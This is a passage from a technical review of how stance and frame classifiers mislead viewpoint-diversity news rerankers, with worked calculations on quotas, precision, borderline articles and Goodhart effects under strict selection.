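The relationship between tone and stance varies across datasets. *tWT–WT* (Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly, 2021) studied tweets about company mergers, where "support" means that the tweet suggests the merger will go ahead. On an automatic sentiment score from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), supporting tweets averaged 0.24 and refuting tweets averaged 0.66. A classifier trained on these tweets could learn to treat negative language as a sign of support.

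### Frames, tone and news category

Frame labels also go with tone. Dattawad and colleagues gave each article a sentiment score with an automatic model and calculated how much of the variation in these scores the frame labels explain:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between the frames' average scores}}{\text{total variation in scores}}$$

The result was 38.3% for the Brazilian articles and 20.0% for the Danish ones. It would be 100% if all articles with the same frame had the same score.

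This could be a real association. Crime is usually bad news, and an article about how rights and burdens are distributed may be more hopeful than one about shortages. Dattawad and colleagues favour this reading and conclude that the choice of frame strongly influences an article's tone. Alternatively, the frame classifier may pick up emotional words and use them to choose a frame, in which case part of the association comes from the classifier itself.

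The data fit both readings, because models produced both the frame labels and the sentiment scores. Oddly, morality was among the more positive frames. If much of the cheerful celebrity news received that label, the frame would look positive regardless of the tone of moral arguments in the news. Comparing hand-made frame labels with the sentiment scores would show how much of the association remains.

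Frames also correlate with news categories such as sport or crime. Dattawad and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for perfect association, and got 0.247 for the Brazilian articles and 0.332 for the Danish ones. Most of the Brazilian portal's categories are states, so its figure is a poor measure of how frames relate to subject matter. The researchers consider the association too weak for frames to be merely relabelled categories, but warn that diversifying frames could steer readers away from the subjects they follow. For example, someone who has read only economic articles about the city charge might get an article about a footballer's divorce, labelled Morality, instead of a moral argument about the charge.

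Mulder and colleagues' reranker substitutes tone for viewpoint by design, because it measures moral judgement by sentiment. It could therefore assign the same moral judgement to angry articles for and against the charge.

### The issue the classifier ignores

The same text can take different stances on different issues. One of the merger tweets that Kaushal and colleagues studied reports that analysts expect one deal to go through and another to fail, so it supports the first and refutes the second. A classifier that isn't given the target deal should do badly on such data.

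Kaushal and colleagues trained BERT to classify stance in tweets about three healthcare mergers and tested it on a fourth. Its average F1 score was 0.720 whether or not it was given the name of the merger, close to the 0.736 for human annotators. The table shows accuracy on five other sets of tweets.

| Tweets about | Issue hidden | Issue shown | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various issues (SemEval 2016) | 70.8% | 73.8% | 57.2% |
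| Pairs of politicians | 67.5% | 69.1% | 41.9% |
| Rumours (2017) | 78.3% | 76.9% | 74.2% |
| Rumours (2019) | 84.0% | 83.6% | 80.8% |
| Encryption | 91.6% | 90.7% | 86.3% |

The first two rows are the most informative, because in the other three even a program that ignores the text does nearly as well. *Stanceformer* (2024) found a similar result on the SemEval tweets, where hiding the issue from a version of BERT trained on Twitter lowered its score by only 1.6%.

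The classifiers could predict the label without the issue because individual words were strong clues. The word "block", for example, appeared in 21.8% of tweets that refuted a merger. To remove these clues, Kaushal and colleagues built a larger dataset in which the same tweet appears with several issues and different labels. They added a reversed version of each merger, so that a tweet supporting the merger refutes its reversal. On this dataset, BERT's average F1 score fell to 0.26 without the issue, barely better than guessing, and to 0.53 with it.

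The fall to 0.26 was almost inevitable, because the researchers built the dataset to defeat classifiers that ignore the issue. The drop from 0.72 to 0.53 is more informative, since it suggests that BERT used the issue poorly even when the issue was in its input. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (2023) gives a more benign explanation for part of the pattern, which is that some replies in discussions of rumours make their stance clear in their own words, so a classifier doesn't need to see the rumour.

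News articles usually name their subject, but many discuss more than one proposal. Suppose an article attacks a parking levy at length because the author thinks a city charge would work better. A classifier that ignores which proposal is under attack would label the article oppositional because of its hostile tone. The reranker would then recommend it to supporters of the charge as an opposing view, although it argues for their side.

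Classifiers can also do the reverse, relying on the issue and ignoring the text. *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (2022) reports that always choosing the most common stance for each issue scored 67%, about the same as a trained BERT model. Language models also have their own leanings. In tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 with plain instructions had an F1 score of only 0.25 on tweets about atheism, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 on the four other issues. Either tendency could lead a classifier to label a plain report on the city charge's start date as oppositional only because most articles about the charge are critical.

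No one seems to have published a test that hides the issue from a current language model and asks it for the stance of whole news articles. K-News-Stance would suit such a test well because its articles cover many issues.

### Style and shared words

Hyperpartisan articles, which are extremely one-sided, often have a recognizable style. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast et al., 2018) examined them through that style. The label covers the extremes of both left and right, so even a perfect detector would not show which side an article takes. A reranker that treated strongly partisan style as a sign of opposition to the reader's views could recommend a rant from the reader's own side and skip a calm, well-argued case for the other.

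A 2019 competition to detect hyperpartisan news also illustrates the publisher problem. According to Baly and colleagues, the organizers supplied 754,000 articles with labels copied from their publishers and 1,273 articles that people had labelled individually. The best systems performed better when they trained only on the hand-labelled set.

The wording of a query can also mislead a reranker. A site might use a language model to rank articles by how well they match a query such as "arguments against the city charge". *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares six rerankers of this kind with BM25, an older formula that mostly counts shared words.

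On a set of fact-checked claims with passages from the web, BM25 put a correct passage first in 66% of cases, and the six newer systems did so in 65% to 73%. The best of them, a model called BGE, agreed with the human label in 73% of cases but with BM25's choice in 88%. To find out which queries cause trouble, the researchers calculated

$$D_S=\max_{\text{correct}}S(q,p_i)-\max_{\text{incorrect}}S(q,p_i)$$

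where $S(q,p_i)$ is the similarity between query $q$ and passage $p_i$, here the BM25 score. A negative value means that some incorrect passage shares more words with the query than any correct one does. The rerankers made more mistakes when the value was low.

GPT-4o outperformed BM25 on questions about Wikipedia, 85% to 46%. A prompt adapted to fact-checking also raised GPT-4o's result on the web passages from 73% to 83%. The researchers did not test news or stance, but the same error could plausibly occur there. A court report headed "Judge rejects arguments against the city charge" shares nearly every word with the query and might rank first. The shopkeeper's piece about empty tills and a quiet high street might never use the word "charge" and rank far below it.

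### Changing the cue without changing the viewpoint

Outlet and tone can be useful clues to an article's viewpoint, but changing them doesn't change what the article argues. This is where causal Goodhart comes in. Suppose 70% of angry articles about the charge oppose it, compared with 20% of calm ones. An editor who wants to offer more opposing articles has 100 calm articles rewritten in an angrier tone and leaves their arguments alone. The classifier now labels most of them oppositional, but the share that oppose the charge is still 20%:

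$$P(\text{oppose}\mid\text{angry})=0.7,\qquad P(\text{oppose}\mid\text{calm, then made angry})=0.2$$

A reranker doesn't rewrite articles, so its own mistakes come from which ones it selects. The causal problem arises when people change articles, or the mix of outlets, to improve the labels. If the *Herald* reprinted a *Courier* column word for word, a classifier that relies on the outlet might give the two copies opposite labels.

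Such changes can also expose or weaken a shortcut. Li, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite training texts in two ways, one that changed the words and sentiment but kept the stance, and one that reversed the stance. They trained a small model on the original and rewritten texts to correct a language model's stance labels. On one dataset of varied topics, GPT-3.5's labels, after correction, had an F1 score of 0.800 and a tone bias of 13 points on the measure above. Some of the rewritten texts contained errors but were still useful for training.

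The researchers then trained the small model again without the texts with changed sentiment. The F1 score hardly moved, at 0.794, but the tone bias doubled to 26 points. A site that compared the two versions only by F1 score would see almost no difference, although the second is much more likely to mistake an angry article for an opposing one.

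## Filling a quota of opposing articles: why mislabelled and borderline ones are chosen

Even if the classifier uses no shortcuts and makes its mistakes at random, the reranker can fill a list with mislabelled articles, because it picks the articles labelled as opposing that the reader is most likely to click. A mislabelled article often suits the reader better than a genuine opposing one.

### From accuracy to precision

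Suppose a reader supports the city charge, and 40 of the 200 candidate articles about the charge oppose it, a base rate of 20%. The classifier correctly labels 70% of the opposing articles as opposing (a recall of 0.70) and wrongly labels 15% of the other articles as opposing (a false-positive rate of 0.15).

It therefore finds 0.70 × 40 = 28 genuine opposing articles and adds 0.15 × 160 = 24 others. Of the 52 articles labelled as opposing, 54% really are. For any base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, the calculation is

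$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}=\frac{0.2\times0.70}{0.2\times0.70+0.8\times0.15}=\frac{0.14}{0.26}\approx 54\%$$

The classifier labels 28 opposing and 136 other articles correctly, which is 164 out of 200, or 82%. That is only two percentage points more than a program would get by never labelling anything as opposing, since 80% of the pool doesn't oppose the charge.

The same formula is easier to use as odds, the number of genuine articles for each false positive:

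$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{R}{F}=\frac14\times\frac{0.70}{0.15}\approx1.17$$

A site can estimate the second factor, which depends on the classifier, from a published test. The first depends on the pool, so the site has to estimate it from its own articles, and test sets are a poor guide to it. In the Korean dataset that Lee and colleagues built, 688 of 2,000 articles (34%) are oppositional, and the example classifier would have a precision of 71%. But the researchers had collected 2,989 articles, and the dataset leaves out plain news reports. If none of the other 989 articles opposed the policy it covered, the base rate in the full collection would be 23%, and the same classifier's precision would fall to 58%.

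### Five slots filled by relevance

Suppose the reranker must show five opposing articles and chooses the five most relevant of the 52. Quota systems need a rule like this because more articles usually qualify than fit. By default, Li and colleagues' system prefers the articles most likely to be reached by a random walk that follows past clicks from reader to article to reader.

If relevance were unrelated to stance, the five would be like a random draw from the 52, and on average 2.7 would be genuine. But a recommender learns relevance largely from clicks, and *Are we human, or are we users?* (Reuver, Mattis and colleagues, 2021) cites research finding that people moderately prefer information that agrees with them. Articles that don't oppose the reader will therefore tend to have higher relevance scores.

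Assume that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that the average is 0 for opposing articles and $g$ for the others. With $g=1$, a randomly chosen non-opposing article outscores a randomly chosen opposing one about 76% of the time. To find the top five, look for the cut-off $t$ that five of the labelled articles exceed on average:

$$28\,[1-\Phi(t)]+24\,[1-\Phi(t-g)]=5$$

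Here $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$. For $g=1$ the cut-off is about 1.93. About 2.7% of opposing articles score above it, compared with 17.6% of the others, whose average is only 0.93 below the cut-off. The articles above the cut-off therefore include 28 × 0.0268 ≈ 0.75 genuine opposing articles and 24 × 0.1762 ≈ 4.2 false positives. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps.

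| How much higher non-opposing articles score on average | Genuine among the five | False positives | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (the reader prefers opposing articles) | 3.7 | 1.3 | 74% |
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 4.25 | 15% |

A diversity measure based on the classifier's labels counts all five articles as opposing in every row. With a gap of 1, each slot has about a 15% chance of holding a genuine opposing article, so roughly 44% of such lists contain none.

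The quota still helps. If the reranker took the five most relevant of all 200 articles, with the same gap of 1, the list would contain 0.08 genuine opposing articles on average. With the quota it contains 0.75, about nine times as many. But the measured number is 5, so an editor would think the problem was solved.

The odds formula shows where the false positives end up. For a labelled article with relevance score $r$, the odds gain a third factor, the ratio of the two normal curves at that score:

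$$\frac14\times\frac{0.70}{0.15}\times e^{\,g^2/2-gr}$$

With a gap of 1, an article labelled as opposing has a 66% chance of really being opposing if its score is 0, 21% if its score is 2, and 9% if its score is 3. The article in the top slot, which readers are most likely to see, is therefore the least likely of the five to oppose their views.

A larger pool makes this worse because it contains more extreme scores. With 2,000 candidates and the same rates, the classifier labels 280 genuine articles and 240 others as opposing. The cut-off for the top five rises to about 3.06, and on average only 0.3 of the five are genuine (6%). Mehrotra and Celis (2020) describe the same effect in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, for a selector that must pick equally from two groups. If most members of group A score higher than most members of group B, and the pool is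 much larger than the selection, then most of the top-scoring items labelled B actually belong to A. News pools can be very large. Li and colleagues chose 20 articles per reader from more than 4,400 in their experiment.

Mislabelled items can also displace correctly labelled ones outside political news. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, found that high-scoring male chess players mislabelled as women reduced the boost a ranker gave to actual women.

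### What the calculation assumes

The example assumes that the classifier mislabels popular and unpopular articles equally often within each group. It also uses the average numbers of correct and wrong labels, 28 and 24, although the numbers in a real pool of 200 would vary. The assumption that scores are normally distributed matters mostly at the high end, since only the top five count. If the scores had an upper limit that many articles reached, the reranker would choose among ties, and the result would be closer to 54%.

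The gap is assumed, but a site could measure its own by having people label a few hundred articles and comparing the two groups' relevance scores for readers whose stance it knows.

Relevance scores contain errors too. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, point out that fairness-aware rankers are often designed as if an item's true relevance and group were known, when in practice both are estimates. In the quota example, random errors in relevance increase the share of genuine opposing articles. Adding random noise with the same spread as the scores would shrink a gap of 1 to about 0.7, measured against the new spread, and about a quarter of the five articles would be genuine. By the same reasoning, a recommender that better predicts the clicks of a reader who avoids opposing articles could leave fewer genuine ones in the quota.

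### Errors or borderline articles

So far we have treated each article as either opposing the reader or not. Placing articles on a scale of opinion shows which ones the reranker picks, and its choice depends on what relevance varies with.

Suppose each article has a true position on the city charge, measured in standard deviations from the average article, with higher numbers more opposed. Informed readers would say that the top 20%, those above 0.84, oppose the charge. The classifier estimates each position with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.9, and labels an article as opposing if the estimate is above 0.87. These values give a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.15, so they describe the same classifier and 52 labelled articles as before.

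In the first case, relevance follows the true position, because the reader strongly supports the charge and is more likely to click an article the more it supports the charge. The five most relevant of the 52 are therefore the five with the lowest true positions. In a pool of 200, they lie below about −0.06 and average −0.4, so on average none of them is a genuine opposing article. An article at −0.06 can get an opposing label only if the classifier overestimated its position by at least 0.93. The reranker in effect picks the labelled articles with the largest classifier errors. This is regressional Goodhart, made stronger because the relevance score is highest for the articles whose labels are most wrong.

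One example is the angry column supporting the charge, described in the discussion of tone. The classifier counts it as an opposing article because of its tone, and the reader clicks on it because of its argument.

In the second case, relevance depends on the same text features as the classifier's estimates. For example, both may use the same language model's embedding of the article. Articles with more supportive estimates also get higher relevance scores, so the five most relevant labelled articles are those with the lowest estimates above the decision boundary. In this pool, their estimates lie between 0.87 and about 0.97.

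An estimate near the boundary doesn't mean that the article is near the boundary. Among articles with the same estimate, true positions follow a normal distribution with

$$\text{average}=\frac{\text{estimate}}{1+0.9^2},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{1+0.9^2}}\approx0.67$$

Articles with an estimate of 0.92 have an average true position of 0.51, well within the neutral range, and only 31% of them have a true position above 0.84. The average is lower than the estimate because ordinary articles that the classifier has overestimated far outnumber strongly opposing ones that it has underestimated.

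| How the reranker picks five of the 52 labelled articles | Genuine among the five | Average true position |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.7 (54%) | 0.93 |
| Relevance follows the classifier's estimate | 1.5 (31%) | 0.51 |
| Relevance follows the true position | none | −0.40 |

Choosing articles just over the classifier's boundary is less harmful than choosing misclassified ones, but worse than choosing at random. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate and it has only two labels, about half of these borderline articles are genuinely oppositional. With three labels, the share can fall to about one third, because the classifier can choose "oppositional" at a probability only slightly above that.

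Real recommenders fall between the two cases, and factors such as topic and recency also affect their scores. Relevance based on clicks should be closer to the first case, because readers react to the actual article. But they choose what to click mainly from the headline, which is often neutral even when the article isn't. Relevance based on text embeddings should be closer to the second case.

Li and colleagues' system combines both. Its random walks use only clicks, not the text of the articles. But a new article has no clicks yet, so the system connects it to the readers of the three articles whose text is most similar. New articles appear all day on a news site, so text determines much of the early ranking, and clicks matter more later.

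The scale also suggests that the quota example is somewhat too pessimistic, because the example gave false positives the same average relevance as all other non-opposing articles. False positives have an average position of 0.27 on the scale, compared with −0.35 for non-opposing articles as a whole, so a reader who favours the charge would find them less appealing. A gap of 1 in the whole pool would shrink to roughly 0.7 among the labelled articles, and about a quarter of the five would again be genuine.

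### Quotas for rare labels

The rarer a viewpoint is, the larger the share of articles labelled with it that are mislabelled. The classifier wrongly gives that label to a fixed share of the articles that don't hold the viewpoint, and there are more of those when the viewpoint is rare. In the table, only the number of genuine opposing articles changes; the classifier, the pool of 200 and the relevance gap of 1 stay the same.

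| Genuine opposing articles in the pool | Correctly labelled | False positives | Accuracy | Precision | Genuine among five slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 15 | 77.5% | 82% | 2.1 |
| 40 | 28 | 24 | 82.0% | 54% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 14 | 27 | 83.5% | 34% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 7 | 28.5 | 84.3% | 20% | 0.18 |

Accuracy rises down the table while precision falls sharply. With only 10 genuine articles, the classifier would have to lower its false-positive rate from 15% to about 3% to keep precision at 54%.

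Quotas add to the problem because they often require more articles with a rare viewpoint than the pool contains. For example, dividing 20 slots equally among three stances gives each about seven. In the last row of the table, the classifier labels about 35 articles as opposing, but only seven of them are. To fill seven slots with genuine opposing articles, the reranker would have to pick all seven and none of the false positives.

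Frame quotas run into this problem sooner than stance quotas because 15 frames divide the same pool into smaller groups. If 1% of articles have a frame, and a classifier recognizes 70% of them and wrongly assigns the frame to 1% of the others, only 41% of the articles with that label actually have the frame.

The effect can go as far as reducing the number of genuine opposing articles. Take a reader whose relevance scores don't depend on stance, and the first pool, in which 20% of articles oppose the charge. A list of the 20 most relevant articles would contain four genuine opposing articles on average, which mirrors the pool exactly. But the classifier labels 26% of the pool as opposing, so the list would have 5.2 articles with that label, and an editor who wants the list to mirror the pool might set a quota of exactly four. The expected number of genuine opposing articles is then

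$$4\times\frac{28}{52}+16\times\frac{12}{148}\approx2.15+1.30=3.45$$

The 12 in the second fraction is the number of opposing articles among the 148 that the classifier labelled as something else. The quota removed, on average, about half a genuine opposing article from a list that was already right. A quota of "at least four" would have done no harm here, because the list already had more than four articles labelled as opposing.

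Mehrotra and Celis make the same argument about job candidates. If two groups score equally well, picking the highest scores represents both fairly, and a quota can upset this if its labels are wrong more often for one group. Minority labels may well be less reliable. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) simulated this case in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* and found that rankers that treated the labels as correct did worse than one with no fairness rule.

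The method of Li and colleagues met its party quotas exactly, but those quotas are based on mentions of a party. Nobody has counted how many of the articles that name an opposition party also present its view. If only a minority do, the calculation above applies, with that minority as the genuine articles.

### Are borderline articles better for readers?

One could object that picking articles just over the boundary is a good thing. A committed supporter of the charge may ignore or resent a furious attack on it, but might read a mildly critical piece to the end. A reranker that fills its quota with the mildest articles labelled as opposing might then serve that reader better than one that picks the strongest ones.

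Reuver and colleagues call the amount of diversity a reader will accept the reader's "latitude of diversity". Even very moderate news may enrage a closed-minded extremist, so they suggest recommending articles only slightly less extreme than those the extremist would choose. An open-minded moderate can get a much wider range. In both cases the recommender would aim for the edge of the latitude, where articles differ as much as possible from the reader's views while the reader is still willing to engage with them.

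Their reason is partly that articles outside the latitude go unread, and partly that such articles may do harm. They cite studies in which people judged information more critically when it contradicted their views, and sometimes came away holding those views more strongly. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023), a study of web searches on disputed topics, also concludes that the ideal amount of stance diversity may lie between the extremes and depend on the reader. It adds that giving climate change deniers and believers equal space can make a largely settled question look open.

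There is less evidence from actual readers. In an experiment with 715 people, *It ain't easy* (2024) varied how much activating language the news contained and how many alternative voices it included. Diversity had at best very small effects on policy support, tolerance and political participation, though its extreme forms may have reduced readers' satisfaction. That supports some restraint in how diverse a list is. It doesn't show that a mildly opposing article works better than a strongly opposing one, because the experiment didn't vary how far each article was from the reader's position.

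Even a neutral article can give a reader the other side's argument. One Korean article on the dog meat ban that Lee and colleagues labelled neutral quotes animal rights groups celebrating the law, but it also quotes the trade's complaint that the law takes away people's freedom to choose their occupation, and mentions a planned constitutional appeal. The oppositional article in the same set describes the opponents' situation in more detail. It quotes a vendor who pays 1.6 million won a month in rent and needs to earn 800,000 won a day but barely makes 200,000. Some supporters of the ban might do better to start with the neutral article.

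But picking articles with borderline estimates is a poor way to find mildly opposing ones. An article counts as mildly opposing here if it opposes the charge less strongly than the average opposing article, which puts it between 0.84 and 1.40 on the scale above. Of the articles just over the classifier's boundary, 22% are mildly opposing, 9% are more strongly opposing and 69% don't oppose the charge. A random draw from the 52 labelled articles would contain a higher share of mildly opposing ones, 27%.

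A more accurate classifier makes borderline articles only a slightly better choice. If the standard deviation of its error were 0.4 instead of 0.9, it would correctly label about 79% of opposing articles, and 79% of the articles it labelled as opposing would really oppose the charge. Mildly opposing articles would then make up about 42% of those at the boundary and 40% of a random draw from the articles labelled as opposing. More than half of the articles at the boundary would still not oppose the charge, compared with about a fifth of the random draw.

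To find mildly opposing articles, a reranker should instead select those with estimates well past the boundary. An estimate of 2.0 looks like strong opposition, but because of the original classifier's errors, articles with estimates of about 2.0 have an average true position of 1.1, in the middle of the mildly opposing range. About 65% of them are genuinely opposing, including about 32% that are mildly opposing.

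The objection therefore holds only if the reader's latitude ends near the boundary and the articles the reranker picks there are more critical of the charge than what the reader would have chosen anyway. The first condition fails for the open-minded moderate, because stronger articles are within that reader's latitude and the quota fills its slots with weak ones. A neutral report may be right for the extremist, but the site can look for articles labelled neutral and count them as neutral instead of getting them through mistakes in the opposing quota. And if relevance follows the true position, as with the angry column in favour of the charge, the article doesn't challenge either reader.

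Latitudes are also hard to measure. Reuver and colleagues propose the idea for research but don't test it, and they note that most people read news anonymously, so a site often has no history to learn from. What readers will accept may also depend on whether they want a quick overview or a new perspective that day. The researchers suggest letting readers report when an article is too far outside their comfort zone. These reports would reflect the article itself rather than its label, but a lack of complaints wouldn't show that the list contained any opposing views, because readers may simply agree with the articles they accept.

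## Ranking by the highest viewpoint score: what happens at the extremes

A quota requires only that an article fall on the opposing side of the decision boundary, and the reranker then chooses among those articles by relevance. A reranker that sorts by $r(a)+w\,v(a)$, relevance plus a weighted viewpoint score, keeps favoring higher viewpoint scores past that boundary. With a large weight $w$, it fills the list with the articles the classifier rates as most strongly opposed. Few of these are borderline, so the misclassified ones are the classifier's most confident mistakes.

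### What a high score is worth

The scale of opinion from the quota example works here too. An article's viewpoint score $S$ is its true opposition $T$ plus a random error $E$, whose standard deviation is now 1 instead of 0.9. By the formula used there for borderline articles, those with a score of $s$ have an average true opposition of

$$\mathbb{E}[T\mid S=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,s=\frac{s}{2}$$

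True opposition and error vary by the same amount, so on average each accounts for half of the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the general formula to describe regressional Goodhart. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

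In a pool of 500 articles, the five with the highest scores average about 3.8 on the classifier's scale and 1.9 in true opposition. The scores overstate the opposition, but 1.9 is still well above the 0.84 at which informed readers in the earlier example would call an article opposing. A stricter selection raises the average true opposition further, to about 2.4 for the top 0.1% of articles. If all errors were like this, sorting by score would be a good way to find opposing articles.

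### One misread article in a hundred

Now suppose the classifier consistently misreads 1% of the articles. Some are satirical defenses of the right to idle an engine outside a school. Others are reports that quote the charge's opponents at length before rebutting them. The misread articles' scores are normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, but their true opposition averages 0. The other 99% behave as before, so their scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

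To find the top 1% by score, look for the cut-off $t$ that 1% of all articles exceed:

$$0.99\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt2}\right)\right]+0.01\,\big[1-\Phi(t-4)\big]=0.01$$

Of 10,000 articles, 100 are misclassified. The 100 highest-scoring articles are those that score above about 3.75, and they include about 60 of the misclassified articles and 40 of the other 9,900. The misclassified articles in this group have an average true opposition of 0 and the others average 2.09, so the average for the top 100 is 0.84.

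| Share selected | Five slots from a pool of | Cut-off | Misread articles among those selected | Average score | Average true opposition | The same with no misread kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 50 | 1.89 | 10% | 2.7 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 500 | 3.75 | 60% | 4.5 | 0.84 | 1.89 |
| Top 0.1% | 5,000 | 5.33 | 92% | 5.8 | 0.23 | 2.38 |

The average score rises down the table while the average true opposition falls, which is extremal Goodhart. Raising the cut-off from 1.89 to 5.33 keeps only one in 1,100 of the ordinary articles that passed before, but about one in 11 of the misread ones. True opposition is highest, at about 1.23, when the reranker selects the top 4% or 5%.

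An accuracy test would barely show the problem. Misreading 1% of articles lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, and a test set the size of the Korean one would contain about ten misread articles.

The result depends heavily on how confidently the classifier misreads these articles. If their scores averaged 2 instead of 4, they would make up only about 9% of the top 1% and 8% of the top 0.1%, and a stricter selection would still yield more strongly opposed articles. A mild bias in a rare kind of article therefore does little harm. The 4 is an assumption, because there appear to be no published measurements of the scores that stance classifiers give to satire or to articles that quote opponents at length.

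### Larger pools and heavier weights

As with the quota, a larger pool makes selection for the same five slots stricter. A pool of 50 contains 0.5 misread articles on average, and about 60% of such pools contain none. A pool of 5,000 contains about 50 misread articles, and only five of them need high scores to fill the list.

For the 200 articles about the city charge, five slots are the top 2.5%. About a third of the selected articles would be misread, and the average true opposition would be about 1.17. This beats every way of filling a quota in the earlier example, where even a random choice among the labelled articles averaged 0.93. The quota example had a slightly more accurate classifier and no misread kind, so if anything the comparison favours the quota. Sorting by score is therefore reasonable for a small pool about a single issue, but it gets worse when the pool covers a whole site.

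A heavier weight on viewpoint has a similar effect. Suppose relevance also follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of viewpoint. The next table shows the five articles with the highest $r(a)+w\,v(a)$.

| Weight $w$ | Pool of 500: misread | Pool of 500: average true opposition | Pool of 5,000: misread | Pool of 5,000: average true opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 0.59 | 12% | 0.70 |
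| 0.5 | 20% | 0.89 | 40% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.98 | 75% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.90 | 88% | 0.31 |
| Viewpoint score only | 60% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.23 |

At a weight of 0.25, a typical misread article gains one point from its viewpoint score and still needs high relevance to reach the list, but at a weight of 2 it gains eight points. The best weight is near 1 in the smaller pool and near 0.5 in the larger one, so a weight that an operator tuned in a quiet week may be too high when an election multiplies the number of articles. The operator can't detect this from the classifier's scores, because the list's average viewpoint score rises with the weight in both pools.

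The form of the score also matters when a reranker combines viewpoint with relevance. Many classifiers output probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Articles with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, so relevance decides between them and the reranker behaves more like a quota. If the system converts probabilities to log-odds, the same articles differ by 2.3, and confidently misclassified articles regain their advantage. The conversion doesn't affect a reranker that sorts by viewpoint score alone, because it preserves the order of the scores.

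### Why the tail of the error matters

Whether strict selection eventually does harm depends largely on how often very large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a measure that, like the score above, equals a goal plus an unrelated error. They calculate how the goal and its correlation with the measure change when selection keeps only the top values of the measure.

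If true opposition and scoring error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and true opposition among the selected articles falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, but very slowly. In the example without misread articles, the correlation is 0.71 across the whole pool and about 0.30 within the top 1%. The score orders the top articles poorly, although as a group they are still the most opposed.

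If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail, and the goal lies between 0 and 1, the correlation drops to exactly zero past a certain cut-off. Beyond that point, stricter selection does not change the average goal.

Power-law errors are worse than normally distributed ones. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error makes it rarer by a fixed factor, however large the error already is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the density as proportional to $x^{-\beta}$. With $\beta=3.5$, errors above a given size are about 5.7 times as common as errors above twice that size. Under a normal distribution, errors above 2 standard deviations are over 700 times as common as errors above 4.

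With power-law errors and a goal between 0 and 1, the average goal first rises and then falls back to the average of the whole pool. On the way, the correlation among the selected items turns negative. To see why, take items with a goal of $g$ whose measure exceeds a high cut-off $m$. Their average measure is

$$m+\frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

With $m=5$ and $\beta=3.5$, items with a goal of 0 need an error of at least 5 to pass, and their measure averages 8.3. Items with a goal of 1 need an error of at least 4, and their measure averages 7.7. The items with the lower goal have the higher average measure because they need larger errors to pass, and power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by a lot.

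If true opposition also follows a power law, the highest viewpoint scores depend mostly on whether opposition or error has the thicker tail. The score is an excellent guide at the top when extreme opposition is more common than extreme error, and a harmful one when extreme error is more common.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the heavy-tailed cases. If the correlation between measure and goal is $\rho$, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share than

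$$\alpha=\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$$

Under the rule, a correlation of 0.99 would allow selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. No stance classifier comes near that. But the rule is far too strict when errors are normally distributed. For the correlation of 0.71 above, it allows no selection at all, although the top 1% in that example averaged 1.89. A site therefore can't set its cut-off from the correlation alone.

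The same risk arises when an operator chooses between versions of a recommender. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 settings of a simple recommender whose suggestions gradually change what a user asks for. Their measure underestimated this feedback but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on this measure reached a satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting reached 56,539. They don't consider this simplified simulation strong evidence about real systems.

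### Errors that depend on the article

So far the error has had nothing to do with the goal. That is unrealistic for news, because a classifier finds some kinds of article harder than others. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the two to be related and sort the possible outcomes into four cases:

| Case | Correlation between measure and goal among top items | Average goal as selection gets stricter |
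|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The 2024 paper uses these names differently. It calls the effect weak when further optimization is useless and strong when further optimization is harmful. With power-law errors and a bounded goal, the effect is strong in the 2024 sense because optimization lowers the goal, but weak in the 2025 sense because the goal falls only to the pool's average, not its minimum.

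Normal errors give the benign case, even when they are related to the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error does. If $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ that of the error and $c$ their covariance, the average goal above a high cut-off $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

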